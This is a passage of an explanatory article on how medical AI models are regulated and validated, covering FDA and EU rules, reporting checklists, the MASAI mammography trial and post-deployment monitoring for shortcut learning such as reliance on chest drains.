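The FDA's draft guidance *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) sets out what the agency wants to see in applications. It describes the problem of shortcuts without using the word "shortcut", warning that a model can learn features unique to a scanner or clinic. The FDA gives the example of a dataset in which every melanoma photograph includes a ruler. It adds that such errors are especially hard to find when the test data contain the same confounder as the training data.

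Several of its recommendations could expose a shortcut:

- Developers should name the hospitals that supplied the data and state when they collected it.
- Test data should generally come from hospitals that supplied no development data. At least three American sites in different regions may be appropriate.
- Developers should report results by sex, age, race, ethnicity, disease characteristics, hospital and equipment, and by other relevant confounders.
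- For tools that help doctors read images, developers should usually compare doctors' performance with and without the tool.

The test at new hospitals could expose reliance on one hospital's metal token, and results broken down by equipment could reveal reliance on a scanner. To catch reliance on chest drains, the developer would have to recognize drains as a relevant confounder and label them, but the FDA's list of suggested subgroups does not include earlier treatment. The FDA does not expect a company to include enough patients in a subgroup for a statistically reliable result unless the company makes a specific claim about that subgroup.

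The recommendations are also not binding. An FDA agenda from early 2026 put the final version on its lower-priority list, and the FDA still listed the document as a draft in July. In October, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reported that AI would be among the agency's guidance priorities for fiscal year 2027.

The rules on monitoring depend on how a device reached the market. The FDA generally does not require a monitoring plan for a 510(k) device, but it can require one for a new type of device or as a condition of premarket approval. All manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions. Reporting works best when someone realizes that the software contributed to the harm.

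### Changing a model after release

Developers often want to retrain a model after its release. Under FDA's final guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), they can describe planned changes in advance in a change control plan. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) explains that they then do not need to submit a new application for each change the plan covers. Other changes can still require one.

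A plan could speed up the removal of a shortcut, but a retrained model can also acquire a new one. Suppose a plan allowed any update that did not lower a pneumothorax detector's overall AUC, and 80% of the test cases had drains. The old version has an AUC of 0.90 for cases with drains and 0.85 for those without, for an average of 0.89. The new version has AUCs of 0.96 and 0.70, for an average of 0.91. It would pass, although it is much worse for patients without drains, who most need it. A safer plan would set a separate minimum AUC for these patients.

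### Decision tools outside device review

Some models that use patient records do not count as medical devices. A 2016 American law excludes certain software from that category if it gives recommendations to health professionals who can independently review the basis for each one. The exclusion does not cover software that analyzes medical images, such as X-ray models, but it sometimes covers models that calculate risk from a patient's record. *FDA Seeks Input On How To Regulate Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a legal article on Mondaq, reports that the FDA issued final guidance on such tools in January 2026 and continues to distinguish them from devices.

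Independent review by a doctor can catch some shortcuts. If a sepsis score rises and the display lists "antibiotic ordered" as the reason, the doctor can see that the score reflects a colleague's suspicion of sepsis. But a list of reasons does not show how accurate the model is before treatment begins. For tools that do not go through device review, the hospital may be the first independent body to check for label leakage, which contributed to the first Epic Sepsis Model's high performance scores.

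### Generative AI

In an August 2026 discussion paper, the FDA (2026) asked for comments on how to regulate devices that use generative AI, such as programs that draft X-ray reports. Mondaq reports that two such programs received "breakthrough" status in 2026, which is meant to speed up development and review but does not mean the FDA has cleared them.

Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes a proposed two-stage assessment modelled on how doctors qualify. Developers would first test a program's medical knowledge, safety and communication on benchmarks, then confirm that it works under clinical conditions, using anything from old patient records to a randomized trial. According to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices*, the FDA is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before release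 if there is more monitoring afterwards.

Many vision-language models can answer without using the image, and such models could score well at the benchmark stage. Testing each program with the image removed or replaced would reduce this risk. Relying on later monitoring would be reasonable only if hospitals can detect missed cases, which is often difficult. The paper sets no requirements.

### Rules in the European Union

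The EU's Medical Device Regulation covers software intended for diagnosis or treatment. An independent organization, called a notified body, generally has to assess software that informs such decisions before it can be sold. Manufacturers must provide a clinical evaluation and keep collecting evidence after release.

The AI Act will add duties for "high-risk" systems, including medical devices that a notified body must assess. Developers will have to document where their data came from, check the data for biases that could affect health, and use data that are sufficiently representative of the intended patients and setting. Hospitals will have to monitor the systems they use.

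A 2026 amendment, the Digital Omnibus, postponed these duties to August 2, 2028 for AI in products already regulated under other EU laws, including medical devices. For uses that the Act lists separately, such as hiring, the duties apply from December 2, 2027. Until August 2028, the Medical Device Regulation remains the main check on medical models.

Representative data can still contain a shortcut. If 80% of patients with a pneumothorax have drains in both the dataset and the hospitals that will use the model, the data represent those hospitals. A developer would satisfy that part of the rule without discovering that the model misses pneumothoraces in patients without drains. The developer could find the problem through the duty to look for bias, but only if someone thinks to check the model's performance on those patients.

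### What reporting standards ask

Journals often ask researchers to follow a reporting checklist. *Artificial Intelligence in Radiology* notes that the right one depends on the type of study. TRIPOD+AI is for prediction models, CLAIM is for AI in medical imaging, and STARD-AI, published in 2025, is for studies of diagnostic accuracy.

| Standard | Data sources | Subgroups and errors |
|---|---|---|
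| TRIPOD+AI | Where and when the data were collected, and any treatments patients received | Performance in key subgroups |
| CLAIM | Where the images came from, and whether the data were split by image, patient or hospital | Patient characteristics in each part of the data, and an analysis of errors |
| STARD-AI | How the data were collected, labelled and divided | Possible bias and differences in fairness |

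The TRIPOD+AI item on treatments is particularly useful for finding shortcuts because it would prompt researchers to mention intensive care for pneumonia patients with asthma, or chest drains in pneumothorax cases. The CLAIM item on how researchers split the data can reveal whether slices of the same CT scan appeared in both training and test sets.

The checklists cover what researchers report and set no standard for how well a model must perform. A team could follow every item, disclose that 80% of its cases had drains, and still publish a model that relies on the drains. Readers would at least know from the disclosure which further test to request.

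### The MASAI trial

The strongest evidence that an AI system can improve screening comes from MASAI, a randomized trial in Sweden. Between April 2021 and December 2022, Lång and colleagues assigned almost 106,000 women to two groups whose mammograms (breast X-rays) were read differently. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram, as is standard in much of Europe. In the other group, a commercial program called Transpara gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. The program also marked suspicious areas on high-risk mammograms.

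The AI group had 6.4 detected cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 in the control group. The number of readings fell by 44%, and false positives barely changed. Finding more cancers is not always a benefit, because some grow too slowly to ever cause harm.

The researchers therefore also counted interval cancers, which are diagnosed after a negative screening and before the next one. Many of these are fast-growing or were missed at screening. In results published in *The Lancet* in 2026, the AI group had 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women and the control group had 1.76.

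| Measure | AI-supported reading | Standard reading |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The ratio of the two interval cancer rates was 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The trial therefore met its main goal of ruling out an increase of more than 20%. The result does not establish that AI reduced interval cancers, because the confidence interval includes 1, and the trial did not measure whether fewer women died. Still, finding more cancers without an increase in interval cancers is good evidence that the screening program worked at least as well with much less reading.

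Readers can accept this result without knowing exactly which features Transpara uses. If it relied partly on a shortcut, the shortcut did not cancel out the benefit in these women. A radiologist also read every mammogram and could still find a cancer that Transpara scored too low. The result might not apply to a system that dismissed low-risk mammograms without a human reader. The trial tested one AI system in one Swedish screening program, so a new type of mammography machine could also change the result.

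### Explanations or outcomes

Researchers disagree about which kind of evidence should be used to judge whether a model is safe to use. Caruana wanted an expert to understand and edit a model before anyone used it on patients, and DeGrave and colleagues wanted developers to use explanation methods before release. Navarro-Ballester (2026), in *Bridging the validation gap in artificial intelligence in radiology*, gives more weight to results, writing that "the ultimate benchmark is not accuracy, but clinical consequence". He distinguishes technical validity (accuracy on a dataset), workflow validity (whether a tool fits into doctors' work) and clinical validity (whether it improves decisions or patients' health).

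Requiring a full explanation could keep a useful system such as the one in MASAI away from patients. It could also give false reassurance, since heat maps can be wrong and experts can miss a harmful pattern in a readable model. Even a model that uses only real signs of disease may not help anyone, for instance if doctors already notice the same signs.

Judging a model only by average outcomes can hide harm to a small group. In a hypothetical trial of a pneumonia model, each group has 2,000 patients, including 100 with asthma. Doctors using the model send the patients with asthma home, and 20 of them die instead of five. Among everyone else, the model prevents 25 deaths. There would be ten fewer deaths overall, despite 15 more among patients with asthma. An expert who saw that the model treated asthma as protective could have prevented those 15 deaths and kept the benefit for the others.

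Outcome trials are also slow. MASAI's interval cancer results appeared more than three years after its last participant joined, and companies may release several new versions of a program in that time.

The most convincing evidence combines a trial of the whole system with separate tests of suspected shortcuts, since a trial alone is often too small for those tests. The study with the newest device count, reported in AuntMinnie's *Most FDA-cleared AI medical devices not tested on patient outcomes*, recommends prospective studies of at least 500 patients around the time of clearance and outcome trials of at least 2,000 afterwards. If 2% of patients have a pneumothorax and 80% of those have drains, a study of 500 patients would include about two cases without drains, and a trial of 2,000 would include about eight. Researchers could learn more about whether a model relies on drains by collecting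 100 cases without them from hospital archives before starting the trial.

### Testing before use

One member of that team, Sebastián Cajas Ordóñez, told AuntMinnie that buyers should ask for a device's trial registration number and main outcome, and ask whether the test patients resemble their own and who was excluded. To look for shortcuts, a hospital should also ask which hospitals and scanners supplied the training data, and request results for patients without known shortcut cues.

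The hospital can then run the model silently on current patients, as Youssef and colleagues propose. Staff should confirm that every input is available when the model needs it. They should also compare scores between scanners and wards and have someone who has not seen the scores check a sample of cases.

### After a new scanner or protocol

A model's performance can get worse even if the model itself doesn't change. *Artificial Intelligence in Radiology* lists new equipment, software updates, revised imaging protocols and changes in patients or treatment as possible causes. The FDA's draft guidance suggests that companies monitor such changes and check for missing or duplicate data.

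Replacing a scanner can help staff test whether a model relied on the old one. For example, a pneumonia model might have learned that images from the ward scanner usually come from sicker patients. After the hospital replaces that scanner, the model's scores for ward patients might fall even if the patients are just as ill. Staff can compare scores from before and after the change for patients from the same ward with similar reasons for an X-ray. A drop would justify investigation, although differences in image quality could also cause it.

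Counting a detector's alerts may not reveal a drop in its sensitivity. Suppose a hospital takes 1,000 chest X-rays a week, 20 of which show a pneumothorax, and a new scanner lowers the detector's sensitivity from 75% to 50% while specificity stays at 95%. The detector would then miss about 10 cases a week instead of 5, but weekly alerts would fall only from about 64 to 59.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
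| Correct alerts | 15 | 10 |
| False alerts | 49 | 49 |
| Total alerts | 64 | 59 |
| Missed cases | 5 | 10 |

Missed cases double, but total alerts fall by only five, which could easily be chance. Checking only the flagged images would not reveal the missed cases either. A random sample of 100 unflagged images would contain, on average, about one missed case after the change, compared with about 0.5 before it.

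Because radiologists read these X-rays anyway, the hospital can compare every report with the model's answer. It should record the scanner, protocol and software version for each image, and report results separately for patients with and without drains. The comparison would still not catch every mistake, because a radiologist who sees the model's answer first may be less likely to notice a pneumothorax that the model missed. Having a second radiologist read some of the X-rays without seeing the model's answer would help measure this effect.
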